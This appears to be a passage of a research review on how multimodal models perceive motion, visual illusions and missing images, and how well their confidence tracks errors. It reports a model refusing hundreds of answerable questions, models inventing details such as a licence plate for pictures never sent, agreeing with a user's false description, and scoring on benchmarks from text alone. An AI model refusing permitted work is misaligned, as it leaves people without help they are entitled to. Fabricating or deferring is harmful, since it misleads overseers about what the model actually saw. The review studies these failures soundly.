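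A simple classifier can get almost no information about speed from SigLIP's vectors here. The task is still possible because the language part can compare frames. By the end of a longer training run, the SigLIP model reached 56%, compared with 99% for the V-JEPA model.

Lee and colleagues' test with a single moving object is another case in which a model did not use information it contained. A classifier could still read the object's direction with about 95% accuracy from the model's last step before the answer. Training on plain shapes left the model's answers 12 points less accurate than the classifier's for cut-out objects in natural scenes.

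Other studies found that models lose information about the direction of time after the encoder. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), a classifier could tell the direction of time with 73.1% accuracy from the encoder's output, but only 53.0% from the late layers of the language model. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) places much of the loss in the transfer from the encoder to the language model. These results need not conflict with Lee and colleagues', because telling whether a video runs backwards is a different task from following one object.

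All four studies used visible scenes, where an object's position can reveal its movement, so their results do not show that multimodal models perceive the shapes in SpookyBench but fail to report them. It is more likely that the models lack the computation needed to recover those shapes, at least if they encode frames separately. Such a model would have to preserve the exact positions of thousands of meaningless speckles in each frame's vectors and then compare them in its language component, which ordinary training does not reward.

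### Seeing a shape and computing it

A model that can run code does not need any of these abilities. Suppose the speckles inside a shape move up by two pixels per frame and those outside move down. A program can shift the second frame down by two pixels and subtract the first. The speckles inside the shape cancel out, those outside do not, and the shape appears in a still image. The program can also read every frame of the file, including those the model would not otherwise receive.

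Models can do much better on other visual tasks when they write code. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 85 realistic still images with tasks such as tracing a tangled rope. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best unaided model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that wrote their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%. Their programs were unreliable on realistic textures, and the agents often failed to detect the errors.

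*Solve Vision with Code* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents and video-generating models the first frame of a puzzle and asked for a video of the solution. Agents based on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1, and the best video model scored 0.67. The gap was widest on the tasks labelled "perception", where the agents scored 0.93 to 0.96 and the video model scored 0.49. Luo and colleagues caution that code can locate and measure objects exactly, which inflates this advantage.

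The model also has to interpret what a tool returns. In an example from *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026), a model received a colour-coded map of optical flow and had to say which way the camera had moved, but it kept changing its interpretation of the colours. A motion experiment should therefore test a model with and without code and report the two scores separately. When the model uses code, the experimenter should keep the program and any image it produced. If the image shows the shape clearly and the answer is still wrong, the model made its error in interpreting the image, not in detecting the motion.

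## Do models use motion in ordinary video?

On SpookyBench, models fail to find objects, such as a duck, in moving speckles. Overseers rarely need models to do this, so the failures matter outside the laboratory only if models also make mistakes on ordinary video when a question requires them to compare frames. Several studies from 2026 tested whether they do.

### Six camera movements

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* describes REVEAL, a set of tests designed so that shortcuts lead to wrong answers. In one test, a program makes the view of a still scene pan left or right, tilt up or down, or zoom in or out, and the observer chooses which of the six movements occurred. People were right 98% of the time. The eight models scored between 13.7% (GPT-5-nano) and 24.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and guessing would give 16.7%.

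Four models scored below 16.7%, the score expected from guessing, and the paper infers that their responses were biased against the correct answer. An ordinary response bias would not lower the score below chance if every movement appears equally often, because a model that always answers "zoom in" would still be right one time in six. To do worse, a model would have to detect something about the movement and then give the wrong answer, for example by confusing left with right.

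Luck could explain the low totals. The published percentages imply 50 clips per movement, or 300 in all. GPT-5-nano got 41 right. Someone guessing would do that badly about one time in eleven, so one such score among eight models is unsurprising. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73 right, which is clearly better than guessing.

GPT-5-nano's score on tilts is harder to attribute to chance, because it got only 7 of 100 right. The procedure for making the videos may explain the low score. As described in the paper, it creates an upward tilt by moving the view down the picture, as a camera tilting downwards would. If the videos were made this way, a model that sees tilts correctly would be marked wrong. But people scored 100% on tilts in both directions, so the mistake may be only in the paper's description.

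Another test in REVEAL shows how a response bias can push scores below chance. A user who claims to be a video expert describes a video wrongly and asks whether the description is true. The correct answer is always "no", so a model that always agrees scores 0%. Ten of the 11 models scored below 50%, the lowest at 25.5%. Because the test has no true descriptions, it cannot separate deference to the user from a general tendency to answer "yes", as the paper acknowledges.

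With real driving footage, the models were biased in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 24 of 118 lane changes, and its published accuracy implies 11 false alarms in the 82 clips without a lane change. That gives a d′ of about 0.3 and a c of about +1.0, which is a strong bias against reporting lane changes. A neutral criterion would have helped little because the model's sensitivity was so low. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a d′ of about zero, while people made no errors.

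The researchers also varied the strength of the synthetic movements, with pans of 10 to 200 pixels per second and zooms of 1.2 to 3 times. Even the strongest models stayed at about 15% to 20% throughout, so they have no measurable threshold for camera motion in this range. Tan (2026), in *Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding*, sorted videos in which the camera moves towards its subject into three levels of movement. At the lowest level, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3 Pro were near or below chance. Three hand-sorted levels are too coarse to give a threshold, but this is the closest published work to a graded motion test on natural video.

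Some of the motion signal is already weak in the encoder. A simple classifier using the output of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder distinguished four camera movements with 39.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper says this signal was never encoded, but with 320 test clips the result is well above chance, so "weak" is a better description. The direction of a single moving object was much clearer in the encoder that Lee and colleagues tested.

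### Pairs that differ only in timing

In *TimeBlind*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 600 pairs of short videos. Both videos in a pair show the same people, objects and background, but what happens is different. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair comes with two questions, such as "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?", and the correct answer to each question differs between the two videos. A model gets credit for a pair only if all four answers are right, which would happen 6.3% of the time by guessing.

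This design defeats static shortcuts because an observer that uses only the scene's appearance has no basis for answering differently for the two videos. If it gives both the same answer, it is right about exactly one, so it scores 50% on individual answers and 0% on pairs. Guessing from the wording of the question fails in the same way. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved 4.5% of the pairs when given a single frame, 1.5% with no video and 3.0% with shuffled frames. We would expect these below-chance scores from a model that answers consistently from static content.

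With one frame per second, shown in order, Gemini 3 Pro solved 48.2% of the pairs and GPT-5 solved 46.3%. Gemini 3 Pro rose to 56.2% at five frames per second but fell to 49.7% at ten. People solved 98.2%, even though they could not compare the videos directly, because the four items of each pair went to different people.

These results do not support calling the best models blind to time. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.2% of individual answers right at one frame per second. A model would get the same score if it detected the difference in 52% of the pairs and answered the rest from static content. Several smaller models were much closer to guessing, including LLaVA-Video-7B at 9.6%.

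Gemini 3 Pro did worst on *TimeBlind* pairs that differ in how an event unfolds, such as its speed, force or extent, solving 37.3% of them. A psychophysicist would measure a just noticeable difference for these properties. *TimeBlind* does not vary them in graded steps, so its scores cannot show how large a difference in speed must be for a model to detect it.

### How much of a score depends on motion?

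Most video benchmarks do not use such pairs, so their scores mix static and temporal information. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) separated the two for seven open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters. The models answered the same questions with the full video, with one frame repeated, with the frames shuffled and with blank frames. The gain from having several frames is full-video accuracy minus repeated-frame accuracy, and the gain from their order is full-video accuracy minus shuffled accuracy.

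The table gives these gains in percentage points for Qwen3-VL on TempCompass, a benchmark of 1,580 questions about 410 videos.

| Subject of the question | Gain from several frames | Gain from their order |
|---|---|---|
| Change in an attribute, such as colour | 52 | 37 |
| Order of events | 21 | 30 |
| Direction | 19 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 1 |
| Action | 5 | 1 |
| All questions | 21 | 15 |

The models clearly use several frames and their order on some questions, but they hardly do on questions about actions. Even with blank frames, they named about half of the actions correctly, compared with 29% for guessing. Extra frames help on speed questions, but their order does not, perhaps because frames in any order show how far something moved. The first column is too low for questions about the order of events, because the repeated frame was the first one in the video and often revealed which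 event came first.

Rahman also played videos backwards. On another benchmark's questions about the direction of movement, where guessing gives 25%, the two sizes of Qwen3-VL named the reversed direction 63% and 79% of the time, and two versions of Molmo2 did so 65% and 60% of the time. These models were therefore not just reporting what such scenes usually look like.

Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 seem to work out the order of frames in different ways. The software attaches a position number to each frame's vectors. When Rahman reversed the frames but let each keep its original number, Qwen3-VL still mostly reported the backwards events, while Molmo2 switched to the forward ones. Rahman concludes that Molmo2 gets the order from the numbers rather than from the visual sequence. Molmo2 may still use motion, because all its visual tokens can attend to one another, which makes the numbers its main record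 of which frame came first.

Expectations about how events normally run still cause errors. TempCompass includes 95 reversed clips, and in six of the seven models, most wrong answers on these clips described the forward event. For example, models said that a building was being constructed when the reversed clip showed it coming apart. *MoHallBench* (2026) also found that ten open-source video models reported human movements that the footage did not support, especially when the first steps of a familiar sequence suggested the next one. An overseer should be especially careful with a report that describes the usual outcome, since the model may have inferred it without evidence from the video.

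### Events that last less than a second

The videos in *TimeBlind* last 8.5 seconds on average, and the difference often lasts for much of the clip. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 1,000 questions about brief events, such as an object falling or a screen element flashing. In a sample of 609 events, 87.7% lasted no more than a second. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 39.6% of the questions correctly, while people answered 84.3% of a sample of 200 correctly.

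The scoring widens this gap. A model got credit for a multiple-choice question only if it answered correctly under each of several orders of the options (four orders for a question with four options). This catches models that favour a particular letter, but it also penalises a model that is right most of the time.

Sparse sampling explains some of the errors, though not the majority:

| Percentage correct at | 1 frame/s | 5 frames/s | 8 frames/s | 16 frames/s |
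|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

At five frames per second, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched Seed-2.0-Pro, which used its provider's default settings. The main ranking therefore partly reflects the frame rate at which videos were sampled. Raising the rate above five frames per second did not improve Gemini's performance.

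Liu and colleagues then had two people check whether the frames that open-weight models received, at eight per second, contained enough evidence to answer each question. The reviewers judged the evidence sufficient for 278 to 291 of 300 questions, depending on the model, but the models got only 21.2% to 31.6% of those questions right. The reviewers knew the correct answers, which may have made the evidence look clearer than it was. Even so, missing frames are unlikely to explain most of the remaining errors.

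The models did use the events to some extent. Shuffling the frames lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 27.3% to 19.4%. On a subset of 300 questions, removing the frames that showed the event lowered the model's accuracy from 30.7% to 15.7%.

### Do laboratory tests predict these errors?

No published study appears to show that a model's motion threshold predicts its errors on natural video. Most studies measure only one of the two. *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026), for example, used synthetic footage because it provides exact labels, and left real footage to later work.

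The best available evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who asked 17 existing models about direction in synthetic and real videos. Accuracy on plain shapes moving over plain backgrounds correlates with accuracy on real videos at 0.78. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Larger and newer models may also be better at both tasks without any specific link between the two.

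Their training experiment is more convincing because it changed a single model. After LLaVA-Video-7B trained on plain moving shapes, its accuracy on direction in real videos rose from 43.1% to 58.6% (guessing gives 39.7%). It reached 64.5% when the training also required it to predict the object's movement from changes between frames. Yet its average on five standard video benchmarks rose only from 69.4% to 69.8%. A skill measured with simple shapes may thus matter for real footage without affecting ordinary benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues also estimated that fewer than 1% of the examples in one large video training set depended on direction.

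These shapes are visible in every frame, however, so the results may not extend to shapes that only motion reveals. One test in REVEAL comes closer to that case by cutting each frame of a natural video into strips and spreading them over several frames, each showing only about a fifth of the picture. On questions about the timing of events, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, while people kept 97% of their correct answers. People have an advantage because human vision briefly retains each image, which fuses rapid frames into a fuller picture. The test also requires combining frames but not detecting movement, so a model could fail it and SpookyBench for different reasons.

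Random-dot tests would separate the two abilities, but there is little data. *CogArena* (2026) tested multimodal agents in behavioural experiments, including one with random-dot motion. A Gemini agent scored above chance in 9 of 10 sessions, but its accuracy rose with coherence as expected in only 4. Kimi, Qwen and a smaller model labelled "nano" never scored above chance overall. These results are counts of sessions, not thresholds, and nobody has compared them with the same agents' errors on natural video.

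The optical-flow networks that did best on ordinary video were among the worst at segmenting random dots, so the two abilities may even be negatively related in these networks.

A direct test would use simple moving patterns to measure each model's threshold for detecting a difference in speed. The same models would then compare pairs of real videos with measured speeds. If the thresholds affect performance on real video, each model's errors should be concentrated in pairs whose speed difference is below its threshold. Among models that answer questions about still frames equally well, those with lower thresholds should also compare speeds more accurately.

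## Do models see visual illusions as people do?

Models that describe the usual event when shown a reversed clip may also describe what a still picture normally shows, even if it has been changed. Visual illusions are a good test of this because an experimenter can alter an illusion while keeping it recognisable.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line whose end fins spread outward looks longer than an equally long line whose fins fold back over it. People who have measured both lines with a ruler still see them as unequal, so the error arises in perception and reveals an assumption built into the visual system. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) compares illusions to error messages, which can teach a programmer more than a passed test.

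Models are hard to test on famous illusions because the figures and their explanations are all over the web. A model that recognises the Müller-Lyer figure can repeat that the lines look unequal, or that they are really equal, without comparing them. An early benchmark, *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023), found signs that larger models agree more closely with people about illusions, but larger models also memorise more text, which could explain the agreement.

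### Altered figures

Ullman drew ten images that looked like famous illusions but weren't illusory, such as Müller-Lyer lines of very different lengths. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a Gemini model treated most of them as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 396 images of six illusions, with half of the images altered so that the correct answer reversed. The models performed at chance overall because they were heavily biased towards the well-known answers.

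In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) added versions of 27 figures without the surroundings that cause the illusion. A model had to answer both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly, so a tendency to say "yes" could not help it.

| Percentage correct | Illusion, unaltered | Illusion, altered | Plain, unaltered | Plain, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 |
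| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 |

All three models average about 48% on the illusions, but they behave differently. GPT-5 noticed about half of the real differences in plain pictures and almost none in familiar figures, so the familiar surroundings must have affected its answers.

Sun and colleagues then told the models to rely only on "direct visual perception". GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on altered size illusions but fell from 98% to 14% on unaltered ones. They conclude that the instruction switches off memory and reveals a visual ability. But GPT-5 still got every equal pair right when the surroundings were missing, so it may have taken the instruction as a question about appearance and reported the difference that people see.

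The researchers also varied the strength of the alterations, but it is hard to estimate thresholds from those results. GPT-5's accuracy on plain pictures fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations got stronger, even though larger differences should be easier to see.

In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (March 2026), Wang and Wang gave models from Google's Gemini Flash family tools for cropping pictures and drawing on them. Without the tools, the models were nearly perfect on unaltered figures but well below chance on altered ones, where they kept reporting an illusion that was no longer there. The correct answer was "yes" for the unaltered figures and "no" for the altered ones, so a bias toward answering "yes" may have contributed. With the tools, a model checking whether a line was straight drew a straight reference line in the right place. The line in the figure visibly curved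 away from the reference, but the model often still called the figure's line straight.

Wang and Wang suspect that the training data contain almost no figures that resemble illusions but aren't, so models learn to treat anything resembling an illusion as one. This would explain the errors on altered figures, though they did not test it by changing the training data.

Removing the surroundings seems to help. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the objects to be compared or added reference lines, changed the prompts, and took a majority vote of five answers. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 98.6% on unaltered figures and 82.4% on altered ones. They also report a rise from 62.75% to 98.41% on a sample of 63 pictures, but 62.75% corresponds to 32 correct answers out of 51, so the two scores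 may come from different sets.

Researchers can also avoid the famous drawings by using photographs of real scenes. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs that had misled people. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 61.4% of the questions correctly. Some questions asked what caused the illusion, so the score reflects explanation as well as perception.

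### How it looks and what it is

"Which circle is bigger?" can be a question about the circles' actual sizes or about how big they look. Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked about actual and apparent features separately in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of genuine illusions. The most common human answers were both correct for 62.5%, because people often misjudged what was physically drawn.

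The researchers then altered the figures so that the circle that looked bigger really was bigger. Of the 21 figures GPT-4o had got right, it now got both answers right for only three, while people got both right for every altered figure. GPT-4o usually said the circle looked bigger but was the same size. Claude 3.5 got none of its 17 right. But it also failed on 15 of the 17 when the surroundings were removed, so recognising a famous figure was probably not its main problem.

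Eiji Watanabe's November 2026 study, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, combined altered figures with a wider range of questions. He drew each of 25 classical illusions in three versions. In the reversed version, the parts that cause the illusion favour the opposite answer or form another variant of it. In the control version, those parts are missing. He made four drawings of each version, varying the colours, sizes and positions, for a total of 300 images.

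Watanabe used eight kinds of wording for each image:

1. a false fact, such as "the bottom line is slightly longer";
2. a neutral question about how the picture looks;
3. a warning not to be fooled by appearances;
4. a question about the physical fact;
5. a statement that the picture is an illusion;
6. the kind of illusion;
7. the name of the illusion;
8. the true answer, followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?"

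The question is about what is physically there only in the fourth wording. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking on and off, answered three paraphrases of every wording 16 times, giving 460,800 answers.

Thirteen of the illusions are two-sided, meaning that the model can name either side or say "same". For these, Watanabe calculated

D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

where n_ill counts the answers that name the illusion side and n_other those that name the other side, over the normal and reversed images together. Suppose a model that ignores the fins says "top" 60 times, "bottom" 20 times and "same" 20 times for each version. The illusion side is the top in the normal version and the bottom in the reversed one. So n_ill is 60 + 20, n_other is 20 + 60, and D is 0.5. The preference for "top" has cancelled out. If the fins also influence the model, it might say "top" 75 times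 and "bottom" 5 times for the normal version, then "top" 35 times and "bottom" 45 times for the reversed one. D is then 120/160, or 0.75.

The other 12 illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Δ is the share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images minus the share on control images, so a model that answers "yes" for every image has a Δ of 0.

| | Haiku, no thinking | Haiku, thinking | Sonnet, no thinking | Sonnet, thinking |
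|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion answers to the physical question | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers about appearance, after hearing the truth | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Real 10% differences detected in control images | 77% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Stimulus-driven illusions, out of 25, after hearing the truth | 6 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

Illusion answers nearly disappeared when questions were about the physical facts and returned when they were about appearance. Watanabe calls an effect stimulus-driven when the confidence interval for D lies above 0.5 or the interval for Δ lies above 0. For Sonnet with thinking, 16 effects met this standard, and D averaged 0.85 even after the model was given the correct information. Sonnet's answers also tended to agree with false information about control images but mostly contradicted it on illusion images.

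For five figures, the models reported the illusion even when shown control images. They said that the Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern moved or shimmered, and that the Fraser figure was a spiral, in 94% to 100% of answers. They reported a triangle in the Kanizsa control in at least 90% of answers and rotation in the "rotating snakes" control in at least 92%. People do not see these effects in such controls, so the models probably recognised the figures and gave the usual answer.

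When asked about the physical image, models almost never gave the answer the illusion suggests, but this is weaker evidence of accurate vision than it seems. In the two-sided comparisons of length, size or shade, the illusion images never contained a real difference, so a model could recognise the figure and answer "same" without comparing its parts. The real 10% differences appeared only in control images, which had no illusion to mislead the model. Sun and colleagues altered illusion figures so that they did contain real differences, and older models did badly on them.

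Watanabe tested models from only one developer and collected no human data, taking the expected answers from the literature. Sonnet showed no effect for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Without human data, we can't rule out that the drawing was too weak to produce the illusion in people. Shinozaki and colleagues had to discard their own Ponzo drawing because only 28.9% of people saw a difference.

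### A figure that models could not name

Watanabe and colleagues also looked for an illusion that models would not recognize. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, a short sloping line points at the top dot in a column of 11. Four models never named the figure in 80 attempts. The 131 human participants judged that the line pointed 4.65 dots from the top on average, and five models also chose dots that were too low.

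The direction of these errors means little, because the correct dot is at the end of the column and every error must be downwards. On the study's scale from 0 (correct) to 10, always naming the middle dot would score 5. People scored 4.15, two Qwen models scored 4.9, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.2. Sonnet's answers averaged about 4 whether it counted from the top or the bottom, so it was probably not locating a particular dot.

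A simple classifier could read the correct dot from the output of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's encoder with an average error of about 0.6 dots. The middle layers of the language part favoured the correct digit, "1", but the late layers replaced it with answers around "5". Naming the illusion or asking the model to ignore prior knowledge barely changed its answer, but telling it the correct answer did change it. The researchers conclude that a human-like bias arises in the late layers, but they ran the layer-by-layer test on only one picture. To show that the "1" came from the slope of the line, they would need to test lines that point at other dots.

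### Shared perception or learned description?

Watanabe acknowledges that his data cannot distinguish between two explanations for his results. Models may share the perceptual effect, so that the surrounding parts of a figure distort how they represent the lines or colours, as happens in people. Or they may have learned a description of the illusion, in which case they detect the fins and apply a rule about what people report. Reversing the fins cancels out a fixed answer, but a model that has learned which fins make a line look longer will still get a D of 1.

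There is some support for the idea that illusions affect models as they do people. Shinozaki and colleagues point to earlier image-processing networks that reproduced classical illusions, which suggests that a network can show an illusion without having read about it. Wang and Wang object that human illusions can go in either direction, whereas models over-report the usual direction. However, Sonnet's answers did follow the reversed images, so this objection does not apply to all of them.

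The better evidence at present favours the view that models rely on learned descriptions of illusions. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) compared models with 256 people who had chosen the longer line or larger disc in illusion images. The models' own answers showed little or none of the human effect, but their estimates of how people had answered reproduced most of it. The models can evidently describe an illusion that does not affect their own choices.

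Sonnet's answers about the rotating snakes also suggest that it applies a rule. With thinking on, it named the direction of rotation that people would see in 99% of its directional answers to the neutral question. Eye movements and blinks contribute to this illusion in people, but a model that receives one still image has neither. Learned knowledge about the order of light and dark segments would explain the answers more easily than a perception of motion would.

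### An experiment that would separate them

A better test would measure an illusion's strength by nulling it, which means changing one line until the two seem equal. The difference at which an observer chooses each line half the time is the point of subjective equality. *Quantifying the Effect of Thermal Illusions in Virtual Reality* (2025) measured thermal illusions in people this way, by subtracting the point without an illusion from the point with one. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* used duck–rabbit pictures to show that vision models have such points too.

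Suppose an observer judges two lines equal when the top one is 9% shorter in the normal figure and 7% longer in the reversed one. The strength of the illusion is half the distance between these points, or 8%. Their midpoint, where the top line is 1% shorter, reflects the observer's preference for answering "top".

To test a model on the Müller-Lyer figure, the experimenter should remove "same" from the options and ask separately which line is longer and which looks longer. People who do not know the figure should show an illusion of similar strength with both questions. A model that only describes appearances should show the illusion when asked which line looks longer, but when asked which is longer, its point of subjective equality should be near a length difference of zero. The experimenter should also vary the angle and length of the fins, because a simple rule predicts the direction of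 the illusion but not how its strength changes with the fins.

Experimenters should include some new figures, measure their effects in people, and keep the results offline until the models have been tested. They should also include similar-looking figures that have no effect on people, or the opposite effect. In the Delboeuf illusion, for instance, a disc looks larger inside a slightly larger ring but smaller inside a much larger one, so experimenters can check whether the effect reverses at the same ring size in people and models. If a model matched the strength of the effects in people on new figures, with both questions, that would be good evidence of a shared perceptual effect.

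## Can a model tell when it has not seen something?

An overseer will rarely have a measured threshold for every kind of picture a model handles. This would matter less if the model's confidence fell whenever it failed to see something, because the overseer could then check the low-confidence answers. But "confidence" can refer to three things: the scores a model gives its candidate answers before it picks one, the confidence it states in words, and whether it declines to answer.

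### Scores that follow the evidence

Kumaran and colleagues studied the scores in their contrast, size and shape tasks, which redraw the irrelevant details of each image. Their measure of confidence was the difference between the scores of the two possible answers. They asked whether it behaves like the evidence d = Δ + ε of an ideal observer. The sign of d determines that observer's answer, and its distance from zero determines how likely the answer is to be right. Four patterns should then appear:

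1. The model chooses an answer more often as the stimulus favours it more strongly.
2. The score difference moves towards that answer too.
3. Among equally difficult pictures, answers with a larger score difference are more often right.
4. As the stimulus gets stronger, confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors.

Researchers call the last pattern a folded X, because the lines for correct and wrong answers start together and spread apart. It may seem odd that errors on easy pictures should be the least confident ones. The arithmetic for an observer whose noise has a standard deviation of 1 shows why:

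| Stimulus strength Δ | Accuracy | Average distance of d from zero, correct trials | The same, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the stimulus is strong, an error occurs only if noise pushes the evidence past zero, and the evidence seldom goes much further. A score that reflected only how easy a picture was would rise for both correct and wrong answers as pictures got easier.

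Qwen 2.5 7B showed all four patterns in all three tasks. In the size task, the score difference rose by 7.2 per unit of stimulus strength on correct trials and fell by 3.7 on errors. In the contrast task, it rose by 8.1 on correct trials and fell by 1.1 on errors. The score difference also predicted correct answers in the contrast task better than the physical difference in contrast did (area under the ROC curve of 0.907 versus 0.864). Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, with two exceptions. Gemma 3's confidence on contrast errors stayed level, and Gemma 4 was at chance in the size task.

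The score difference can reveal noise but not bias. In the size task, Qwen treated two circles as equal only when the lower one's radius was about 6% larger. The fitted curve implies that if the lower circle is 3% larger, Qwen will usually choose the upper one, and that its confidence in this wrong answer will be even higher if the real difference is smaller.

Kumaran and colleagues then let Qwen give or withhold each of its answers to the contrast task. The prompt told it to abstain if an answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and those it gave were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all answers. Its choices were more closely related to the score difference than to the physical difficulty.

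Qwen was far more cautious than the 60% rule required. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those were right. The researchers had settled on 60% by trial and error, because Qwen almost never abstained under more lenient prompts and almost always did under stricter ones. They describe its policy as close to an ideal cut-off on the score difference, because the two agreed on 91.6% of trials. However, two policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers at random would agree on 78%. Qwen could rank its answers by reliability, but it did not apply the 60% threshold.

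The pattern was weaker for complex scenes. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about blurred pictures of geometric objects, such as whether two groups contained the same number. The score difference still helped to predict correct answers, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.03 to 0.07 compared with the amount of blur alone. But confidence on errors no longer fell as the picture got sharper, and in Qwen's counting it rose. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this does not refute their account, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so nobody knows what an ideal observer would do. Even if they are right, an overseer can no longer rely on errors on clear pictures having low confidence. Qwen also answered "yes" so often that the researchers analysed only the questions for which "yes" was correct, so its results do not measure its confidence when it reports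 an object that is not there.

### Pictures that nobody sent

A missing picture is the extreme case of a perceptual limit. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details in over 60% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro reported the Texas licence plate BYR 3342 and, for another question, a crowd of exactly 98 people. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. When they added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90% and 100%.

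These rates depend on the method. GPT-5 classified the replies, and any reply counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty, so a refusal for another reason could count as one. The models received the questions through programming interfaces; in the ordinary chat products, their replies mentioned the missing picture more often, although a line saying "Number of attachments: 1" was enough to bring the mirages back.

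Mirages can also be correct, which weakens the evidence from benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues removed the pictures and videos from six benchmarks, and four models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, partly through lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with pictures and 47.9% without, keeping 63% of its accuracy. Guessing among four options would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 45%. With the same correction, the share is 52% on a medical benchmark and 57% on a microscopy benchmark. On these three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 therefore gets about half of its above-chance accuracy from the text alone.

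Developers often look for questions that don't require the picture by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks with this instruction than when the picture was removed without comment. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the question, while a model that answers as if it had the picture also exploits hidden regularities in the benchmark. But they tested only one model, and the instruction also asked for a reason, which may explain part of the drop by changing how GPT-5.1 worked through the questions. Removing the picture without comment is still a stricter check, because a filter based on guessing will miss many questions that don't require the picture.

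A model can top a benchmark using only hidden regularities in the text. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning up a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without seeing the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on microscopy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. But the procedure keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer and removes many that a model could have answered from the image, so the lower scores probably understate what the models can see.

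### Results on current models

Some newer models are much better at reporting that a picture is missing. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from 1,116 questions about laboratory data and counted how often 28 models reported the missing picture and gave no answer. The average was 9.2%, but the rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | Accuracy with pictures | Accuracy without | Cited the missing picture |
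|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |

OpenAI's models have improved quickly. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol cited the missing picture in only 15.0% of cases. These rates may understate what the models can do, because the prompt asked for an answer, and a guess with a warning did not count. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused 500 of the questions even when it had the pictures, so its row is hard to compare with the others.

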